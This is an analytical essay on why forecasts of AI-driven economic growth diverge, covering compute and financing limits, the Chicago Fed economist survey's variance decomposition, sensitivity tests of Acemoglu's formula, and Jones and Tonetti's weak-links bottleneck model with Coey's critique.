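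Shortages of particular parts appear earlier. Besides the processors themselves, AI chip output in 2025 depended on high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins the memory to the processor, according to an earlier edition of Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The market researcher IDC says that AI orders and supply agreements now take about half of all memory capacity, according to Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (December 2026). AI companies can double their share once more by outbidding phone and computer makers. After that, they can get more memory only as fast as the industry builds factories or improves its chips.

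Cloud companies used to pay for data centres out of the cash their businesses generated. That cash has been growing by about 23% a year, while capital spending has been growing by 70%. Epoch AI projected that spending would exceed it around the third quarter of 2026. If the two were equal at $730 billion and kept growing at those rates, the companies would need about $2.2 trillion of outside money in the third year alone. According to FactSet (2026), they have already turned to debt, new shares and leases. Alphabet recently raised $85 billion by selling shares. Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in a year.

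Outside investors can change their minds quickly. On November 5, 2026, the Nasdaq Composite index fell 5.5%, as The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*. An index of chip shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. Reuters reported that investors were worried about financing, the returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow construction. If a company's shares fall by a fifth, it has to sell a quarter more of them to raise the same amount.

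One bad autumn is weak evidence about compute growth over a decade. At the end of October, the four companies' spending plans had barely changed since July, and Microsoft had cut its plan by $5 billion only because other firms were late in delivering capacity. In August, an Epoch AI study of Anthropic concluded that finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. The longer-term danger is that the investment boom will end in the usual way, which according to S&P Global (2026) happens when the return on the next investment no longer exceeds the cost of financing it. AI developers will reach that point early if their customers continue to gain as little as the surveys of 2026 suggest.

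Local opposition is a newer obstacle. On November 3, 2026, US voters sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures in ten states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Capital B reported that opponents objected to higher utility bills, water use and air pollution. A company that loses a vote can build elsewhere, and it doesn't need many places, since the 86 sites that Epoch AI tracks hold about 44% of the world's AI compute. For the next few years, the votes are therefore more likely to delay the build-out than to stop it. A build-out ten times as large would need many more willing communities, or much larger sites in the ones that agree.

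### What a slowdown would delay

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate how much later AI would reach particular abilities if compute grew more slowly. They assume that effective compute determines METR's time horizon, and that developers improve algorithms by running experiments, which also take compute. From 2019 to 2025, both the horizon and OpenAI's research compute grew at steady rates. In their model, this implies that

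future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth / past compute growth)

with growth measured on a logarithmic scale. If compute takes twice as long to double, so does the horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues base their estimates of future compute on OpenAI's spending projections from 2025, in which growth slows from about 2028. They project that AI will reach a 50% success rate on month-long software tasks in 2033, instead of 2029 as the old trend implies, and an 80% success rate seven years later than that trend implies. The delay is longer for harder goals because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown.

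Whitfill and colleagues checked the model on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the algorithms stay the same and only compute varies. The horizon rose with compute at a similar rate in both families, but flattened slightly among the largest models. Allowing for this flattening increased the delay for week-long tasks from two years to seven. Including human researchers made little difference; halving compute growth still cut horizon growth by about 45%.

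Later data don't fit the proportional rule well. The study starts from a horizon that doubles every seven months. The doubling time has since fallen to about four months, even though growth in the supply of new chips has slowed since 2023. The best models can already do week-long tasks, and at that pace they would manage month-long ones in 2027, before the slowdown in OpenAI's projections begins. Reinforcement learning has probably raised the horizon faster than compute alone would have.

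The study's dates are therefore outdated, but its main point may still be right. If developers need compute both to find better algorithms and to benefit from them, a fall in investment reduces capability by more than the loss of chips alone would. The main way this could fail is if AI quickly improved its own algorithms without more compute, which Whitfill and colleagues rule out by assumption. Ho thinks a shortage of compute would probably prevent this, but leaves considerable room for disagreement.

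### Solar panels and nuclear reactors

Potlogea and Ho call *GATE* an integrated assessment model, a term from climate economics for models that combine the economy, energy use and the climate. Climate modellers also had to decide how far ahead to project a falling cost. In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labour needed to build an aircraft fell by about 20% each time cumulative production doubled. Economists call this kind of relationship a *learning curve*, and the cost of solar panels has followed one for decades.

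Many climate modellers did not trust the past trend in solar costs to continue. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projection was 2.6% a year and none was above 6%, but the cost fell by 15% a year. Some models included a minimum cost that solar power later undercut. Cotra and Davidson underestimated algorithmic progress in much the same way.

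By contrast, Grubler (2010), in *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up*, found that nuclear reactors became more expensive as France built more of them. In computing, processor clock speeds rose for decades and then stalled in the mid-2000s because faster chips ran too hot, although manufacturers kept fitting more transistors on each chip.

An economist has good reason to extend the trend in hardware price-performance for ten years, with a margin of error, but much less reason to assume that data centre construction will keep up. AI chips are more like solar panels, which are small, identical and factory-made, so manufacturers get a lot of practice making them. A data centre that needs its own power supply and the consent of its neighbours is more like a nuclear reactor, a huge project that builders adapt to each site and to changing safety rules.

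The solar forecasts also succeeded in predicting the cost of a panel, not total spending on panels. Extrapolating the growth of solar spending far enough would also have produced a figure larger than world output. Algorithmic efficiency is even harder to forecast this way, because a learning curve needs a standard product and a count of units produced, and researchers don't yet agree on how to measure a year of algorithmic progress.

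## How much of the gap between forecasts the capability assumption explains

Better projections of compute would bring growth forecasts closer together only if forecasters disagree mainly about what AI will be able to do. After comparing the published forecasts, Cunningham concluded that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". On this account, forecasters differ much less about how fast firms will adopt AI or how easily it can replace human services.

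The Forecasting Research Institute tested the claim in its survey, which Ezra Karger and colleagues published as a Chicago Fed working paper in March 2026, and found the opposite. The economists surveyed disagreed far more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about whether it would arrive. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because disagreement about capability affects growth forecasts only to the extent that forecasters expect capability to affect growth.

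### The Chicago Fed survey

The researchers surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks, 401 members of the public, and 38 *superforecasters*, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took about eight hours to complete. Only 121 of the 4,866 experts they contacted are in the sample. The researchers reweighted the economists' answers by experience and region, but people willing to spend a working day on a survey may still differ from their peers.

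Respondents gave a probability to each of three descriptions of AI in 2030:

- In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical work. It finishes years of research in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

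An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as people are today, whether or not firms are using it. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39% probability, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. Respondents then forecast US GDP growth, giving both the growth they expected and the growth they would expect under each scenario. The table shows the median forecasts for what they expected and for the rapid scenario, in per cent a year.

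| Group | 2025–2029, expected | 2025–2029, if rapid | 2045–2049, expected | 2045–2049, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| AI experts | 2.5 | 3.7 | 3.0 | 5.3 |
| Superforecasters | 2.5 | 3.7 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| General public | 2.4 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 4.5 |

These answers are already a problem for Cunningham's claim. If forecasters disagreed only about AI's capabilities, economists who assumed that machines would outperform people at most work by 2030 should have forecast growth close to the 18% or 30% in the most aggressive models, but their median forecast was 3.3%. They pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity, and they expected an ageing population, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips to hold growth back.

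Some forecasts are much higher than the medians. If progress is rapid, the typical economist's 80% range for the late 2040s runs from 1% to 7%, and at least a quarter of the AI experts gave a central forecast of 10% or more. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, people with the highest growth forecasts for 2030 tended to expect scientific breakthroughs, which Acemoglu leaves out of his estimate.

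### Four sources of spread

The researchers fitted a probability curve to each economist's answers and pooled the curves. They measured the spread of the pooled curve by its *variance*, the average squared distance from the mean. For growth in 2025–2029, the total variance is about 2.2, or a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. They then divided the total variance into four parts.

| Source of the spread | Share of total variance |
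|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

Most of the spread in forecasts is uncertainty. Among economists, disagreement about AI's effects accounts for about fifty times as much of the spread as disagreement about its capability. The pattern is similar for AI experts (14.3% of the spread against 0.5%) and for economists' forecasts of the late 2040s (19.4% against 0.3%).

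The capability share is tiny even though economists don't agree about AI. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario 6.7% or less, and a quarter gave it 20% or more. A rough calculation shows why this hardly matters. For two scenarios, the derivation in the paper's appendix reduces to

variance from capability disagreement = (spread of probabilities)<sup>2</sup> × (difference in growth)<sup>2</sup>

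If economists' probabilities for rapid progress have a standard deviation of 0.1, and they expect rapid progress to raise growth by 1 percentage point, then differences in those probabilities contribute 0.1<sup>2</sup> × 1<sup>2</sup> = 0.01 to the variance of their growth forecasts. This is less than half a per cent of 2.2. Working backwards from the published shares gives similar values, with a standard deviation of about 0.08 and a growth effect of just under 1 percentage point.

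Now suppose the same economists expected rapid progress to raise growth by 20 points. The result would be 0.1<sup>2</sup> × 20<sup>2</sup> = 4, nearly twice the present total, although nobody had changed their mind about AI. It would also be eleven times as large as the variance that now comes from disagreement about effects. (Each economist's own uncertainty would grow even more, so capability disagreement would still be a modest share of the whole.)

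An example in the paper's appendix shows the same reversal. Two hypothetical forecasters expect rapid progress to raise growth from a little over 2%, one to 8% and the other to 6%. The first gives rapid progress a 40% chance and the second gives it 10%. Disagreement about capability accounts for 11% of the variance, and disagreement about effects accounts for 3%. The method is the same as in the survey, but rapid progress adds about five points to growth in the example, compared with one in the survey.

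The 0.3% shows only that capability is unimportant to the forecasts of people who expect little growth from it, not that capability is unimportant to growth itself.

### What the survey could not separate

The researchers warn that their scenarios are loosely defined. Each one combines research, programming and robotics, so two economists who assume "rapid progress" may imagine AI with different abilities. One might also expect AI to barely reach the rapid scenario, while another expects it to go far beyond. The decomposition would count both differences as disagreement about economics. The researchers think the problem is limited, because respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in mental work and slower progress in robotics.

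That reply is more convincing for 2030 than for 2050. The scenarios describe AI in 2030 but don't specify how it develops over the next twenty years. An economist who expects AI to keep improving quickly after 2030 and one who expects it to stall could choose the same scenario and give very different forecasts for 2050. The survey records this disagreement about capability as a disagreement about AI's effects.

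The decomposition also merges the slow and moderate scenarios, because the researchers asked for ranges only for the rapid scenario and for growth overall. Economists disagree widely about the probability of slow progress, with the middle half giving it anywhere from 17% to 60%. But their median growth forecasts for the slow and moderate scenarios differ by only 0.6 points, so counting this disagreement would raise the capability share to around 2%, which would not change the conclusion.

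A bigger limitation is that, as the researchers acknowledge, their sample may not include the most extreme beliefs in the AI industry. They also acknowledge that displaying historical data prominently may have pulled forecasts towards the past. When pooling the forecasts, they capped growth at 10% to stop a few outliers from dominating, so a forecast of 30% counted as 10%. The cap is reasonable for describing typical opinion, but it makes the survey a poor guide to the gap between Acemoglu and *GATE*.

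In February 2026, the median economist in a second panel gave rapid AI progress a 20% chance, twice the figure in the main survey, yet the panel's median growth forecast for 2025–2029 was still 2.5%. This is only a partial check because the panels contain different people, but it fits the view that most economists would change their growth forecasts very little if they became more optimistic about AI.

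The published forecasts at the two ends of the range differ on both how likely rapid AI progress is and how much growth it would add. Suppose a sceptic gives rapid progress a 10% chance and expects it to add 1 percentage point to growth, while a believer gives it a 90% chance and expects 20 points. The sceptic's average forecast is then 0.1 points of extra growth, and the believer's is 18. If the sceptic adopted only the believer's probability, the sceptic's forecast would rise to 0.9 points. Adopting only the believer's growth estimate would raise it to 2. Most of the gap closes only when both change, so neither Cunningham nor the survey can show that one cause explains all of it.

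### Raising Acemoglu's inputs

A more direct test is to take one economic model, raise its capability assumptions and see how far the forecast moves. Acemoglu's formula suits this test because it multiplies its inputs, which come from exposure ratings, a cost model and workplace experiments. Each row below changes one more input, except the last, which sets every input to its limit.

| Assumption | Exposed | Worth automating | Saving on labour | TFP gain in ten years | Per year |
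|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's estimate | 20% | 23% | 27% | 0.66% | 0.07% |
| Every exposed task is profitable | 20% | 100% | 27% | 2.9% | 0.3% |
| Half of all tasks are exposed | 50% | 100% | 27% | 7.2% | 0.7% |
| AI saves most of the labour | 50% | 100% | 80% | 21% | 2% |
| AI does everything, with no labour | 100% | 100% | 100% | 53% | 4% |

The formula is an approximation for small changes, so the lower rows are rough. For example, if the cost of producing everything falls by 21%, the same resources can produce 27% more, which is 2.4% a year instead of 2%. More investment would raise growth further.

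Capability therefore matters a lot at the lower end of the range. If AI saved 80% of the labour on half of all tasks, Acemoglu's forecast would exceed Goldman Sachs's, even with the rest of his model unchanged. Not all of that increase would come from capability, because the share of tasks worth automating also depends on whether firms can buy AI as a shared service or have to build their own.

How much of the larger gap this closes depends on whether the gap is measured in percentage points or in multiples, so any claim that capability explains "most" or "little" of the disagreement should come with the scale used. In percentage points, an extra 2 points a year is only a tenth of the way from Acemoglu's forecast to an extra 20. On a logarithmic scale, it is more than half the way, because 2 points is about thirty times his forecast and 20 points is about three hundred times.

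AI Frontiers describes a 25-fold gap between Acemoglu's and Korinek's forecasts and attributes it to disagreement over whether AI's present limits are permanent. That figure compares Acemoglu's total for a decade with Korinek's growth in a single year; the annual ratio is about 250. Removing every limit on AI in Acemoglu's formula, as in the last row, would greatly reduce that ratio but still leave growth of about 4% a year against Korinek's 18%. AI Frontiers treats slow institutions and automated research as separate disagreements. Explaining the gap also requires at least one more, over whether AI only saves labour or adds to its supply.

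### Workers that an economy can build

In Acemoglu's formula, there is no further gain once firms have made the cost savings. In Korinek and Suh's model and in *GATE*, the economy can keep building more machine workers, so growth can continue for as long as investment does.

This still doesn't guarantee fast growth. In Korinek and Suh's fully automated economy, each unit of capital produces 0.5 units of output a year, and a tenth of the capital wears out. To grow by 18%, the economy must build 0.28 units of new capital for every unit it already has, which takes 0.28 / 0.5, or 56%, of its output. If people invested 20% of output, which is closer to what rich countries do today, the new capital would only replace what wore out, and growth would be zero.

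Two economists who agree that AI will do every task could still forecast growth of 0% and 18% if they assume different saving rates. The cost of the machines matters just as much. Erdil and Besiroglu get growth above 30% with only a fifth of income saved, because they estimate that an AI worker would cost about $15,000. Capability as defined here includes cost, so a forecast of explosive growth depends on AI doing the tasks cheaply enough for the economy to multiply its workforce quickly.

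Feedback from output to investment and research can speed this up. In *GATE*, this feedback starts long before AI can do every task, and growth passes 20% when AI can do only 30% of tasks. That result depends on how much the other 70% hold the economy back.

### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, argue that tasks not yet automated hold back economic growth a great deal. They call these bottlenecks *weak links*. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports that Charles Jones illustrates the idea with the space shuttle Challenger, which was full of advanced technology and broke apart in 1986 after a rubber seal failed.

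The strength of the bottlenecks depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. At zero, tasks are useless except in fixed proportions. If AI provides unlimited output on tasks that account for a share *s* of the economy's costs, and nothing else changes, total output rises by a factor of

(1 / (1 − *s*))<sup>σ/(1−σ)</sup>

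Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, at 0.3. Software accounts for about 2% of US GDP, so at that elasticity, unlimited free software would raise GDP by less than 1%. They also consider AI that can do unlimited amounts of half the work humans do, which is worth a third of GDP. That would produce a one-time increase in GDP of 18%.

*GATE*'s default settings imply a σ of about 0.6. With this value, unlimited AI labour on half of all tasks roughly triples output if the displaced workers move to other tasks. With Jones and Tonetti's σ in the same formula, output does not quite double. AI has the same abilities in both calculations, so the difference comes entirely from economic assumptions. This difference is larger than the effect of most of the changes to Acemoglu's inputs.

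Jones and Tonetti have some evidence for the lower value. The estimated elasticity between capital and labour is 0.3 in one review of many studies and between 0.4 and 0.7 in recent papers. They argue that these figures are upper limits for σ, because firms can also respond to prices by changing which tasks they automate. Epoch AI used the same kind of evidence for *GATE* without this correction, so the model's bottlenecks are probably too weak.

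The history of computing is also evidence of strong bottlenecks. According to Conversable Economist, Jones notes that a desktop computer today has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet its owner is nowhere near 100 million times as productive. The share of US business income that goes to computers has fallen from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though the amount of computing has grown enormously. When an input becomes abundant and its share of income falls, other inputs are usually limiting output.

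This is a serious objection to any model that derives growth directly from compute. But it is weaker evidence about AI than about computers, because most of that extra computing went into tasks that computers could already do. Compute-centric forecasters expect more computing to enable computers to do new tasks. If it does, the share of income that goes to computers could rise again, as it did in the late 1990s.

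### The same bottlenecks with faster machines

Jones and Tonetti's historical work supports the compute-centric side. They estimate that at least 87% of US TFP growth between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, even with machines still improving at those tasks. Better machines helped mainly by taking over more tasks, which a fixed exposure list rules out.

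The exact percentage is much less certain than the argument. Jones and Tonetti measured automation by asking ChatGPT to list the important tasks in each industry and estimate how far firms had automated them in each period, a method they call "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half ChatGPT's estimate, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improved than people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. With a σ of 0.1, the lost growth is at least 57% instead of 87%.

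Jones and Tonetti turn this history into a forecasting model with feedback. Research produces ideas, ideas improve machines, and better machines take over more tasks in both production and research. Output rises, and a fixed share of it pays for more research. They run two versions of the model. In one, machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as they have in US business as a whole. In the other, all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, which is 9.5 points a year faster than people.

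| | Machines improve as in the past | All machines improve like computers |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in 2030 | About 2% | 6.1% |
| Growth in 2040 | Still close to 2% | 9.6% |
| Later | 2.5% by 2075 | Infinite income before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people |

The bottlenecks and the investment rate are the same in both columns, so faster machines alone add more than seven percentage points to growth in 2040. This supports Cunningham's claim better than anything in the survey. Jones and Tonetti regard the two versions as extremes and expect the future to be a mixture of the two.

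The columns differ so much because the strength of the feedback differs between them. When total output rises by 1%, the extra research and investment eventually raise output per person by a further Φ per cent. If Φ is below 1, each round of feedback is smaller than the last and growth settles down, but if Φ is above 1, each round is larger and growth keeps accelerating. Φ is 0.95 if machines improve as they have in the past, and 2.06 if all machines improve like computers.

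Even a Φ of 0.95 eventually produces growth of 19% a year, close to Korinek and Suh's 18%, but the economy takes so long to get there that people would notice little difference for decades. Much of the disagreement between these models is therefore about timing. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) attributes the delay to weak links, since growth speeds up only after machines have taken over the vast majority of them. For example, people still have to decide which matrices to invert, even though computers do the inversion very quickly.

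Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by 2040 in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post written after a talk by Jones, on the view that automation will happen earlier than Jones allows. The post quotes 13% growth in 2040 for the faster version of the model, instead of 9.6%. Jones and Tonetti say their March draft is preliminary and its numbers may change.

### Can AI remove the bottlenecks?

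In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), Dominic Coey accepts the model as an account of past automation but doubts it will persuade anyone who expects explosive growth. Coey argues that nothing in the model is specific to AI and that an economist could have built it ten years ago.

One of Coey's objections is that research in the model improves all tasks together, through a single stock of ideas. In reality, companies would direct research at a task that holds back the whole economy, because improving it would be extremely valuable. Bottlenecks could then end much sooner than the model implies. Targeted research would help most where the obstacle is technical, such as a robot's inability to handle soft objects. It would help less with nursing or teaching, where productivity has grown slowly even though people have long had strong reasons to raise it.

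Coey also notes that the model does not separate AI research from other research, so AI cannot improve itself faster than it improves everything else. The research parameters also come from past data. If AI helps scientists choose better experiments and combine earlier findings, each dollar of research could yield more ideas than before. Jones and Tonetti assume that new ideas get steadily harder to find, and a modest change to that assumption could push Φ above 1 even in their slower version.

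Another suggestion is to add digital workers to every task and let investment multiply them, much as *GATE* does. Coey thinks this could directly relieve the main drag on growth in the model, the slow improvement of human labour. But capital in Jones and Tonetti's model can already replace people completely within a task, and investment already increases the amount of capital. Digital workers would add something only if they were good at the tasks that existing machines do badly. Whether they will be depends on AI's capability, even though the model represents this as an economic bottleneck.

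The two sides of Cunningham's distinction overlap here. If a task limits output because no machine can do it, better AI could remove the bottleneck, so a forecaster's view of capability should change the forecast a great deal. Other bottlenecks would remain however capable AI became. A clinical trial has to wait to see whether patients recover, a regulator may require a human signature, and some parents will want a person to teach their children. Surveys and models that use a single number for all bottlenecks don't separate these two kinds.

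Coey concedes that suggesting extensions is much easier than building them, but a simple comparison would still help. *GATE* already has digital workers, and its users can set how easily tasks substitute for one another (σ). Running it with Jones and Tonetti's σ of 0.3 and investment at its actual level would show how much of its rapid growth depends on the assumed path of capability and how much on generous economic assumptions.
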